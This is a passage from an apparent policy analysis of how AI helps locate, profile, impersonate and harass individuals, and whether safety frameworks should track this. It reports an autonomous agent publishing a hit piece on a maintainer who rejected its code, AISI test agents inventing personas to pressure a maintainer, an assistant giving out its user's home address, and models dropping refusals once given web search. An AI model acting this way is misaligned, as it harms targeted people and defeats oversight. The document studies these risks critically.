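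In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from naming only the workplace to mentioning a coworker and a shared project. Each additional level raised the odds that workers said they would click by 28%, so going from the lowest level to the highest would roughly double them. The workers knew that every email was fake, and their survey answers may not match what they would do with a real one.

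The workers' comments help explain why extra facts sometimes backfire. Details that matched their routines made an email more believable, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious, as did a request through an unusual channel. The workers had supplied those facts themselves, whereas a stranger has to rely on a compiled profile, which is likely to contain some errors.

### Which claims hold up

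There is good evidence that language models can infer basic traits from writing that contains clues to them, and that an email with a few correct details gets more clicks than a generic one. There is also good evidence that a model with hours of first-hand material can predict a person's survey answers better than their demographics would. There is little evidence that a model can work out how a particular person will behave in a new situation. The persuasion experiments also don't support the popular fear that a file of personal facts lets AI talk someone into almost anything.

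None of these studies tested requesters who know the target personally. The persuasion experiments gave models a few demographic facts or a paragraph about a political issue. A former partner could give a model years of private messages, tell it what the target is ashamed of and whom she trusts, and correct its mistakes. Park and colleagues' results suggest that individual prediction depends on this kind of first-person material, and the phishing trials suggest that the accuracy of details matters more than their number. A stranger with a web search is at a disadvantage on both counts. Modeling may therefore add most to the threat from people the target already knows, a group researchers have hardly studied.

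## Acting against a person: publishing, impersonating, harassing

Locating, identifying, aggregating and modeling all give a requester information about someone. Usually a person still has to act on that information before the target comes to harm, such as by publishing it or turning up at the target's door. An AI agent can now take some of these steps too. In agentic doxxing, an agent finds information about someone and then discloses it or contacts them, for example by posting their address or writing to them.

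### Three degrees of involvement

An AI system can answer a question about a target, carry out a harmful task someone gave it, or choose a target itself without being told to attack anyone. These cases differ in who made the decision, but the harm doesn't necessarily increase from one to the next. Giving a stalker a correct address can do far more harm than publishing an insulting blog post that no human ordered.

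Grok did the least serious of these, publishing, when it revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012, according to CyberScoop. She said her legal name became public only after Grok gave it out, and that other AI scrapers then spread her details across the internet. An answer alone isn't agentic doxxing, because the requester still decides what to do with the information. But a chatbot that replies in a public thread publishes the information by answering.

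The target's own assistant may even reveal where they live. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the online sale of a keyboard. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse gave a buyer Robb's home address, agreed to a pickup, and messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when he arrived late at night, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer was harmless, and Robb might well have given him the address himself. But a stalker posing as a buyer could have got the address the same way, and Robb would have had no chance to become suspicious.

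Some people are building tools to carry out the whole search. Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, reports that researchers at Open Measures found at least three AI doxxing tools that had appeared since October 2025 on a forum whose members coordinate harassment. The creator of one called it fully autonomous and claimed it could produce a complete dossier from a single request. The researchers also found finished dossiers on at least four private people.

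Participants in harassment campaigns used to search dozens of sources by hand, so the tools mainly save labor and let people without search skills take part. The forum's users warned that the models could mix people up or invent details.

### What web-enabled agents did in tests

*When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested mid-2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on three tasks that attackers used to do by hand. It compared models without web access, models that could search, and models that could also open pages and follow links.

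| Task | Best result | Who judged it | Average cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting contact details | Correct email for 95.9% of the professors found | Human annotators | About 2 cents |
| Writing a post in the target's name | 93.9% judged authentic | Three language models, by majority vote | Up to 3 cents |
| Drafting a phishing email | 46.7% said they would click | 60 recipients, in a survey | Up to 4 cents |

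These results are weaker than they look. In the first task, an agent was given a university's name and listed its computer science professors with their contact details. The researchers call the 95.9% "precision" in the paper's abstract, but they asked for each professor's details five times and counted a success if any answer was right. A real requester wouldn't know which answer to trust. Universities also publish these work addresses for people to use, and a list of a whole department doesn't single anyone out. The students were a harder test because they publish less about themselves, and only the agents that could follow links did well at finding even their names.

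In the second task, the agents wrote social media posts in the names of 50 professors. The 93.9% is for GPT-4o's posts recommending AI research, which would surprise few readers coming from a computer science professor. The figure fell to 73.5% when the posts claimed that language models are highly secure against misuse. Without web access, GPT-4o scored 75.5% and 40.8% on the two claims, so web access helped more when the claim was less believable. Human reviewers agreed with the models' verdicts more than 90% of the time on a sample of posts. But the researchers had no genuine posts for comparison, so the test can't show whether an impersonation would fool a colleague who knows how the professor writes.

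The phishing result comes from a survey that asked people what they would do with emails written using only their email address. For the most effective of the seven types of email, 46.67% said they would click. The abstract describes this as a click rate "boosted" by 46.67%, but the figure isn't an increase over a baseline. The trials that counted real clicks on tailored emails are a better guide.

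The costs are for agents that could only search, but the best results on the first two tasks came from agents that could also open pages. Even so, the search has become cheap. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that agents answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost.

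The models' safeguards depended on the task. Gemini always refused to collect contact details or write phishing emails, but it did write impersonation posts. When asked for posts impersonating ten well-known technology figures to promote a cryptocurrency, Claude without web access refused for six of them and Gemini refused for two. Both wrote the posts for all ten professors tested. The famous people therefore got more protection, although they can probably correct a fake more easily than a professor can.

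With web search turned on, the same models wrote the posts for the famous people too. GPT-4o and Claude also refused to write emails asking for passwords or money when they had no web access, but wrote most of them once they had it. These models are more than two years old, so their refusal rates don't describe current ones. But *Profiling for Pennies* later found that chatbots that had declined to profile people also stopped refusing when they could search the web.

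The posts went to evaluators and the emails went into a survey, so the experiment shows how well agents can prepare an attack but not what happens when they carry one out.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets agents work across the internet with little supervision. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every contribution.

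The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. According to Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent had gone through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite and had searched the web for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact.

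The post resembles what Douglas calls delegitimizing doxxing because it was meant to damage his credibility, but it relied on accusations instead of private material. It didn't reveal where he lived or his name, which he already used in his work.

Some readers believed the agent's post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the post. This is his impression, and it doesn't show that the post hurt his standing with people who matter to him. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using Shambaugh quotes that an AI system had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

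Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He understood at once that an AI agent, not an obsessive stranger, had written the post. Someone who knew less about agents might have feared a physical attack. Shambaugh had already removed his details from data brokers, and he had time to publish a reply the next day.

#### What the operator did

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, they call the project a "social experiment". They say they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and that when it reported a comment, they usually told it to reply without consulting them. They deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and say their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to "act more professional". They left the agent running for six days after the attack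 and haven't explained why.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. It also included instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information. Nothing in it called for attacks on anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was.

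Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence, which he discusses on The Shamblog, is a record showing that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it a message at any time, so the record doesn't show whose idea the attack was.

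Much of the remaining evidence comes from the anonymous operator, who has an obvious reason to play down their part. 404 Media warned that people were overhyping such agents, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans. The 75% figure is a reasonable guess, but someone more suspicious of the operator could defend a much lower one.

An angry contributor could have written a similar post in an evening without AI. If the operator ordered the attack, the agent saved them an evening's work and gave them something else to blame. If they didn't, the agent contributed much more, because no human seems to have wanted to attack Shambaugh. He argues that the difference hardly matters, since harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. That is true for the target, but the difference matters for prevention, because measures that look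 for malicious users will miss an operator who only wanted some bugs fixed.

#### A case with better records

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes AISI's account of the worst run, in which the agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a piece of open-source software and invented online personas to push the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Models from two companies were involved, according to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026).

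Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the agents had a hacking task and open internet access, and the testers had turned off some safety filters.

In both cases, the target was a maintainer who controlled something the agent needed for its task. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that agents acting without direction may be most dangerous to people who approve or reject things, such as moderators and reviewers, even when nobody has a grudge against them. The AISI case fits the definition of a person-directed capability less well than Shambaugh's, because any other maintainer who could approve the code would have served the same purpose.

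### Stalkers who used chatbots

Court records provide clearer evidence about human offenders. James Florence pleaded guilty in federal court in Massachusetts in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and a judge sentenced him that July to nine years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) describes how he created 62 accounts for a campaign against more than a dozen women he knew.

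Florence used one woman's name, image and personal details to build at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. He admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) that if a stranger asked one of the chatbots where she lived, it could give her real home address and invite the stranger over.

The same document shows how much he had done without chatbots. He had been putting women's faces on other people's nude bodies since at least 2011. In 2012 he made a fake Facebook account for another victim, listing her address and phone number. By February 2023, months before the first chatbot, he had posted doctored images of the woman he later targeted with chatbots, along with her home address, phone number and driver's license. He was also an IT professional who knew how to hide his identity.

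The chatbots saved Florence from answering strangers himself, since a chatbot can hold many conversations in a victim's name while its creator is asleep. They gave him no information he didn't already have. The woman received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers. It isn't possible to say how many resulted from the chatbots, because he had also posted her name, image or details on at least 15 websites.

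Prosecutors accuse a man of harassing a Georgia college student for months with fake accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images, according to WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026). If the charges are true, the images came from AI, but the fake accounts and messages didn't require it. Florence's early fakes show that someone could make such pictures with ordinary editing software, though it took more work.

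Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). The indictment described ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" and said it encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*.

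Dadig could have traveled, made threats and recorded a podcast without ChatGPT. The chatbot allegedly gave him approval when many friends would have told him to stop, but it is hard to know how much that mattered. His lawyer told the court that Dadig was severely mentally ill at the time and that Florida hospitals had admitted him three times that fall, TribLive reported. Encouragement is also at the edge of the category, because it concerned Dadig's own behavior more than any fact about the women.

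凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on USA Today, describes a fourth case, in which OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, which checked on the woman and then arrested him. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

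He had harassed her with calls, texts and social media messages, using phone numbers generated by apps, and he needed no chatbot for any of it. The records given to the sheriff contained only his side of the conversation, so they don't show whether ChatGPT discouraged him or made things worse. But OpenAI had something to report only because he used ChatGPT. Such reports are still rare, and OpenAI could not have made one about a man who kept his plans in a notebook or used a model on his own computer.

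### Why nobody can count the cases

There is no reliable count of AI-assisted stalking or doxxing. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment, with a link to Shambaugh's post.

Public incident databases depend on published reports, which can arrive late. The Justice Department announced Dadig's indictment on December 2, 2025, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026) dates from May 30, 2026, more than two months after he pleaded guilty. The entry also records the stalking of 11 women as one incident, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of victims.

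Many cases will never reach a database, because the target has to notice the harassment, someone has to discover that the offender used AI, and a court or reporter has to make it public. Fake images and impersonating chatbots are easier to discover since other people see them. If a man asks a chatbot for his former partner's address and waits outside her home, she doesn't see his question, which may survive only in his account and the company's logs. Known cases therefore probably underrepresent the use of AI to search for information about a person, even though the tests of locating and profiling suggest that AI is good at it.

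The figures could also overstate AI's role. A mention of ChatGPT makes a stalking case more newsworthy, so a database may include cases in which AI made little difference. More entries could mean more attacks, or only that more stalkers now use chatbots, as much of the population does. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many of the offenders would have stalked someone without AI. Florence, for example, had been stalking for about 15 years before he built his first chatbot.

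## Whether these harms form a risk class of their own

AI companies sort dangers into classes so that someone has the job of dealing with each one. Once a company lists biological weapons as a class, for example, it tests new models for that ability and plans what to do if a model has it. The argument for giving person-directed capabilities the same status has five steps:

1. Someone who uses these capabilities can do grave harm to a single target.
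2. AI lowers the cost of harming each target.
3. Existing risk categories either miss these harms or scatter them.
4. The cases share features that call for the same treatment.
5. So they deserve a class of their own.

Cases like James Florence's 16-year campaign against women he knew strongly support the claim about grave harm. The claim about cost holds better for some abilities than others. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account or compiling a profile now costs a few dollars, but there is little evidence that AI can predict how a particular person will behave.

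Readers can check the claim about existing categories against the documents. Whether the cases call for the same treatment depends on what that treatment would be. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that creating a new class would do more good than spending the same time and attention on other risks.

### What the frontier frameworks count

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower bar because of legal requirements in California and the EU. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion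 in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately avoided a legal definition with a specific threshold. It still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe" risks and, since April 2026, some "significant" risks that may appear at lower capability levels.

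| Framework | Level of harm | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Governance | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); harmful manipulation; loss of control |
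| Anthropic | Existential threats, global destabilization | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm, and significant harm for some risks | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |

OpenAI's examples of "harmful manipulation" are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, though the term might seem to cover a scammer's tailored message to one victim. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a manipulation threshold for models that could systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, leading to "additional expected harm at severe scale". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside that framework, through rules for its models and investigations of misuse.

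OpenAI's definition of loss of control comes closer to covering these harms, because it includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that blackmailed one person would fit that wording, but a single case probably wouldn't count because the document is about severe harm. A post like the one attacking Scott Shambaugh isn't one of the listed crimes.

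OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Finding a hidden person is a plausible and measurable danger, and it may be irreversible because a stalker who learns an address can't unlearn it. It is hardly novel when data brokers already sell the address, but it may be when an agent identifies the person behind an anonymous account. The framework excludes it because it doesn't meet the severity criterion.

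The companies still address smaller harms outside these frameworks. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, OpenAI notes that its other safeguards address many harms below its threshold, and Google has separate responsibility practices. A company can also test a skill that isn't in its framework, as Anthropic did with geolocation. But a usage policy mainly restricts what customers may do, while under a framework the developer commits to looking for an ability before release. None of these frameworks includes that commitment for finding or profiling a private person.

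The omission can spread beyond the companies. Their frameworks were a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2026, Anthropic was proposing that Congress let the government block models that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

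OpenAI may yet change its thresholds. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that two events prompted this. OpenAI's Astra model had neared a critical threshold for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Both events were about cybersecurity, so neither gives OpenAI a reason to start counting harm to individuals.

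### The European list

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how to meet them. Its safety chapter, which applies to models with "systemic risk", requires every signatory to assess four such risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation.

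The entry on manipulation mentions personalized targeting, but only of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It could therefore cover a deception tailored to a finance minister but would not cover one tailored to the minister's retired neighbor.

Early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights, where harms to individuals would have fit more naturally. The third draft moved these violations to a secondary category, which human rights groups called a downgrading. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the companies that build products on it should answer for uses that infringe people's rights.

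The drafters' reasoning fits some cases well. Meta AI's suggested questions about Kalie Robins's daughters were a product feature, and testing the model alone would not have revealed them. But Meta, OpenAI and xAI each make both the model and the product, so the most popular chatbots have no second company to take over the responsibility.

The final code is a compromise that keeps fundamental rights off the list but requires developers to look for other systemic risks. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might write this into its own rules. It defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm" to, among other things, public safety or fundamental rights. Thousands of separate stalking cases could meet that description, so a developer could treat person-directed capabilities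 as a systemic risk under the code, though the developer makes the first judgment about whether they qualify.

### Where privacy taxonomies put the same harms

The frontier frameworks don't cover most person-directed harms, but privacy scholars had already categorized them. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the legal scholar Daniel Solove described 16 harmful activities in four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading people's private lives.

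Hao-Ping Lee, Yu-Ju Yang and colleagues (2024) updated Solove's list in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* They examined 321 documented AI privacy incidents and asked whether AI had created a new risk, worsened an old one or made no real difference. They identified 12 risks, of which 11 came from Solove. The one they added is "phrenology/physiognomy", in which software infers someone's character or other traits from their appearance.

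The table matches person-directed harms to the closest definitions in each list.

| What happens to one woman | Solove | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger follows her movements through her photos | Surveillance | Surveillance |
| An agent links her name to her anonymous account | Identification | Identification |
| An agent builds a profile from scattered posts | Aggregation | Aggregation |
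| Someone posts her address from a public record | Increased accessibility | Increased accessibility |
| A chatbot poses as her and invites strangers over | Appropriation, distortion or intrusion | Distortion or intrusion |
| Someone makes a sexualized fake image of her | Distortion or exposure | Exposure |

One stalker could do everything in the left column, and each act would go into a different category. The categories also include many cases with no chosen target. "Identification" covers a camera that scans a crowd as well as a man looking for his former wife, and "aggregation" covers advertising profiles of millions of people. A count of incidents in each category therefore wouldn't show how many involved a single target.

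Solove and Lee's team wanted to explain what happens to people's privacy, and sorting by what someone does with the information serves that purpose. The scattering is a problem only when a company or government wants to know whether AI is making it easier to hurt individuals, and has to piece the answer together from half a dozen categories.

Of these harms, tailored persuasion fits existing privacy taxonomies worst. Solove's nearest category, decisional interference, mainly concerns government intrusion into personal decisions, and Lee's team left it out of their 12 categories. Their taxonomy would count the profile a scammer uses to tailor a message as aggregation, but it has no obvious category for the deception itself.

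### A 1% rise in stalking

In *Stalking Victimization, 2019*, the latest official US count, the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that about 3.4 million people aged 16 or older were stalked that year. If AI raised that number by 1%, there would be 34,000 more victims a year. The 1% is only an assumption, since no study has measured AI's effect on stalking and the true figure could be zero.

No single stalking case would come near OpenAI's lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, because a stalker usually pursues one person or a few. The higher threshold, in the Preparedness Framework, doesn't require a single incident, so separate harms could in principle add up. But 34,000 victims would each have to lose about $5.9 million to reach $200 billion in damage, or about 6% of them would have to be killed or gravely injured to reach 2,000. Most stalking causes fear and disruption without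 injuring anyone that badly.

The official survey would probably miss the rise too. Stalkers targeted about 1.3% of the population in 2019. Even a perfectly random sample of 100,000 people would have a margin of error of about 5% of that figure, or 180,000 victims, which is more than five times the assumed increase. AI could therefore harm tens of thousands more people a year without crossing the companies' thresholds or noticeably changing the national statistics.

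The number of victims is also an incomplete measure. If a woman moves to escape a former husband who is stalking her, and he uses an AI agent to find her new home, the number of stalking victims stays the same even though she is in much more danger.

### Privacy and search engines

Most of these harms are privacy harms, so critics can fairly ask why they need a separate class. A separate class would change who has to look for the problem and when, though it wouldn't identify any wrong that Solove overlooked. Much of a company's privacy work concerns data it holds, such as its users' conversations and the text it trains on. An agent that finds a stranger's home by reading public web pages may use none of that data, so the company could protect its records perfectly and still release an effective tool for stalkers.

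Another objection is that search engines and data brokers made people easy to find long ago. How much this matters depends on the starting point for measuring AI's effect. Companies have already chosen starting points for assessing weapons risks. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical threats compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed starting point prevents each new model from looking harmless because it is slightly better than the last one.

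If 2021 is the baseline, the objection holds for many home addresses, which brokers were already selling, but not for linking accounts to names, which Lermen and colleagues' system did far better than the older method. This is a reason to measure the abilities separately, and perhaps to leave out address lookups where a broker already sells the address.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, releasing a model also probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable when one company decides about one model, but if every developer applied the same rule to models' ability to find people, each could cite the least safeguarded chatbot on the market as a reason to do nothing.

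### Too varied or too minor

Working out where a photo was taken, identifying who runs an account and faking an image are different skills, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in another. But accepted risk classes such as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) are varied too. OpenAI builds safeguards mainly for the biological and chemical threats, and says outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. CBRN still makes sense as one class because all of these threats can kill many people and similar rules about testing and access suit them.

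Person-directed capabilities share other features. The target is absent and usually can't object, the same request may be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it, and the harm comes one person at a time. These features support some common treatment:

- Evaluators should report the cost and accuracy for each target, and include harm to people the system wrongly names.
- Companies should let people complain or ask for protection without having an account.
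- Incident databases should count victims as well as events.

The claim that all these cases call for the same treatment is only partly true, because they differ in how a model should decide whether to refuse. A model needs context before working out where a photo was taken, because a journalist and a stalker may ask the same thing. It needs much less context to refuse to make a sexualized image of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. Modeling a person poses another problem, because a single prediction may look like ordinary advice about how to talk to a boss or a sister. The claim holds best for locating, identifying and aggregating, which all give the requester information about someone who isn't present.

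A more serious worry is that the new class would take attention away from catastrophic risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills ten million people. Most people would consider the expected 10,000 deaths a year worse than 34,000 additional cases of stalking. Safety teams also have limited time. Anthropic says it wants its framework to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and OpenAI is dealing with a model that escaped its test environment.

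There is a good reason not to lower the thresholds for disasters far enough to include stalking. If 50 deaths and one leaked address triggered the same response, either the response to the deaths would be too weak or developers could hardly release anything. But a company can have more than one level of response. Google DeepMind already has "tracked" levels for significant risks, and applies safeguards in proportion to the risk. These levels cover CBRN and AI research and misalignment, and the company says it may add others.

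The competition for attention may also be smaller than it seems, because many of the tests are cheap and a company's privacy or trust-and-safety staff could run them without involving the people who study pathogens. Some results would be useful to both groups. For example, the attempted cyberattack in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge depended on influencing one software maintainer.

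### Mass surveillance as the larger danger

In countries where the state can read messages, track phones and search camera footage, a risk class built around single targets probably focuses on the lesser AI threat to privacy. The state can watch the whole population, which a stalker can't do, and a dissident there has more to fear from the police than from a stranger with a chatbot.

Limits on state surveillance restrict what officials may collect. They wouldn't protect a woman whose former husband is looking for her, because he isn't an official and may need only public pages. The two dangers also call for different evidence. Judging a surveillance program requires knowing how many people it covers and what the authorities do with the results, while judging an AI agent that finds people requires knowing how often it finds someone who is trying to hide.

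Mass surveillance and the targeting of individuals overlap when a government collects messages in bulk, uses them to compile a list of people, and then pursues the people on it. A rule that covered only the collection would not cover the pursuit, which is the step that brings officials to someone's home.

### When harm to one person reaches many

In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator and former speaker of the state House, and her husband in their home. The same night he shot and wounded a state senator and the senator's wife and went to the homes of two other legislators. An FBI affidavit described notebooks with the names of dozens of officials and a list of people-search sites. The House had been evenly split, so Hortman's death gave one party a majority until a special election.

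The attack shows how harm to one or two people can affect a whole state while remaining far below a threshold of 50 deaths. But it is weak evidence about AI because the sites in the notebook already sold what the gunman needed, although an AI agent might have saved him some time.

AI could matter more for critics of a government who live abroad and write under pseudonyms, because no broker sells the name behind an anonymous account. Freedom House, an American organization that tracks political rights, recorded more than 1,200 physical incidents of governments pursuing people outside their borders between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions and detentions. Many of these incidents had a single victim. A state that killed 60 exiles one at a time would never meet a threshold that counts deaths in a single incident. OpenAI's category for manipulation mentions undermining democratic processes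 through campaigns to influence people, but not through finding and hurting them.

States have exposed critics without AI. In 2019 US prosecutors alleged that Saudi Arabia had recruited two Twitter employees to look up information about its critics, and that one of them had accessed data on more than 6,000 accounts. An AI agent that works from public posts doesn't need an insider, and at $1 to $4 an attempt, running it on 6,000 accounts would cost $6,000 to $24,000.

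It would also be far less reliable than Twitter's own records. If the error rate were the same as in the Hacker News test, about 440 of the 6,000 attempts would name the wrong person. Critics who fear prison also probably reveal less about themselves than programmers do.

Political cases therefore give developers a reason to test for deanonymization even if they care only about large-scale harm. But if that were their only reason, they might protect ministers and well-known dissidents and leave everyone else exposed. In Kim and colleagues' impersonation test, some models were already more protective of famous people than of ordinary professors.

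### Three ways to classify the harms

A company or government that accepts part of the argument could create a separate class, add a subclass under misuse, or keep its existing classes and mark every case that singles out a person. Its choice would affect which cases it catches.

| Case | Separate class | Subclass of misuse | Mark on existing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man asks a chatbot for his former partner's address | Covers it | Covers it | Marks it under misuse |
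| An agent attacks a maintainer without orders | Covers it | Misses it | Marks it under loss of control |
| Meta AI names a child to a curious viewer | Covers it | Misses it | Marks it under privacy |
| A spy tailors a phishing email to a power-plant engineer | Covers it, as does cyber | Covers it, as does cyber | Marks it under cyber |

A separate class has the widest reach and is the easiest to notice. It gives one team responsibility for the whole problem and produces one set of figures to track. But it duplicates work that other teams already do on phishing and manipulation. It also groups sexualized images, which a developer can simply prohibit, with working out where a photo was taken, which a developer can't prohibit without harming journalism.

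Treating these harms as a subclass of misuse would be easiest, because companies already have rules, monitoring and staff for misuse. The label fits stalkers and scammers well, but misuse requires a person with bad intentions. Robins had none when she clicked on Meta AI's questions, and neither did MJ Rathbun's operator, if the operator is telling the truth.

Marking cases across existing classes suits these capabilities best, because whether a capability is person-directed depends on how someone uses it. This approach doesn't change the thresholds for disasters, and it would still let a researcher count every case with a single target, whichever team handled it. But it makes nobody responsible for acting. An incident could be marked in five databases while each team assumed that another was dealing with it.

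A developer could fix that weakness by attaching a duty to the mark. If a model or product feature made it substantially easier to find, identify or profile someone, the developer would have to measure the change before release and name the person responsible for the response. This would provide most of what supporters want from a separate risk class for locating, identifying and aggregating information about people, the capabilities with the strongest case for common treatment. Sexualized images and tailored persuasion could remain under separate rules.

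## How to measure the risk

A test of a person-directed capability can measure four things. Capability is what a model can do when no safeguards limit it, such as how often it correctly identifies where a target lives. Willingness is how often it agrees to help. Uplift is how much more a requester achieves with the model than with the tools they already had. Harm is what happens to targets as a result.

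### From capability to harm

Capability and willingness can differ greatly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives an example from cybersecurity. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the known software flaws in one benchmark with safeguards turned off, but scored zero with the default safeguards on. Some of those safeguards are filters outside the model, but a refusal has the same effect on the requester whether it comes from the model or a filter, so it makes sense to measure the willingness of the whole product.

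A high refusal rate can also hide a lack of ability, as it did for the chatbots in *Profiling for Pennies* that stopped refusing once they could search the web.

Uplift depends on how capable the model is, how often it agrees to help, and what requesters could already do. Suppose a model finds a share *c* of targets when it agrees to look and accepts a share *w* of requests, and requesters could find a share *b* without it. If they go back to their old tools after a refusal, the uplift is *w* × (*c* − *b*). With *c* at 60%, *w* at 50% and *b* at 25%, the uplift is 17.5 percentage points. If requesters could already find 60% of the targets through data brokers, it would be zero.

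Persistence raises *w*. If tries were independent, a model that refuses 90% of the time would have about a 65% chance of answering at least once in ten tries.

Harm also depends on how many people try. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for someone they want to hurt, and 250 succeed without AI. With the model above, 425 would succeed. But easier searches may also attract people who wouldn't have tried without AI. If 500 more people search and succeed at the same rate, they add about 212 successes, more than half of the total increase. A trial that assigns everyone a search can't detect this effect. Some successful searches also lead to no harm, because the person does nothing with the address.

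### Anthropic's tracking and surveillance tests

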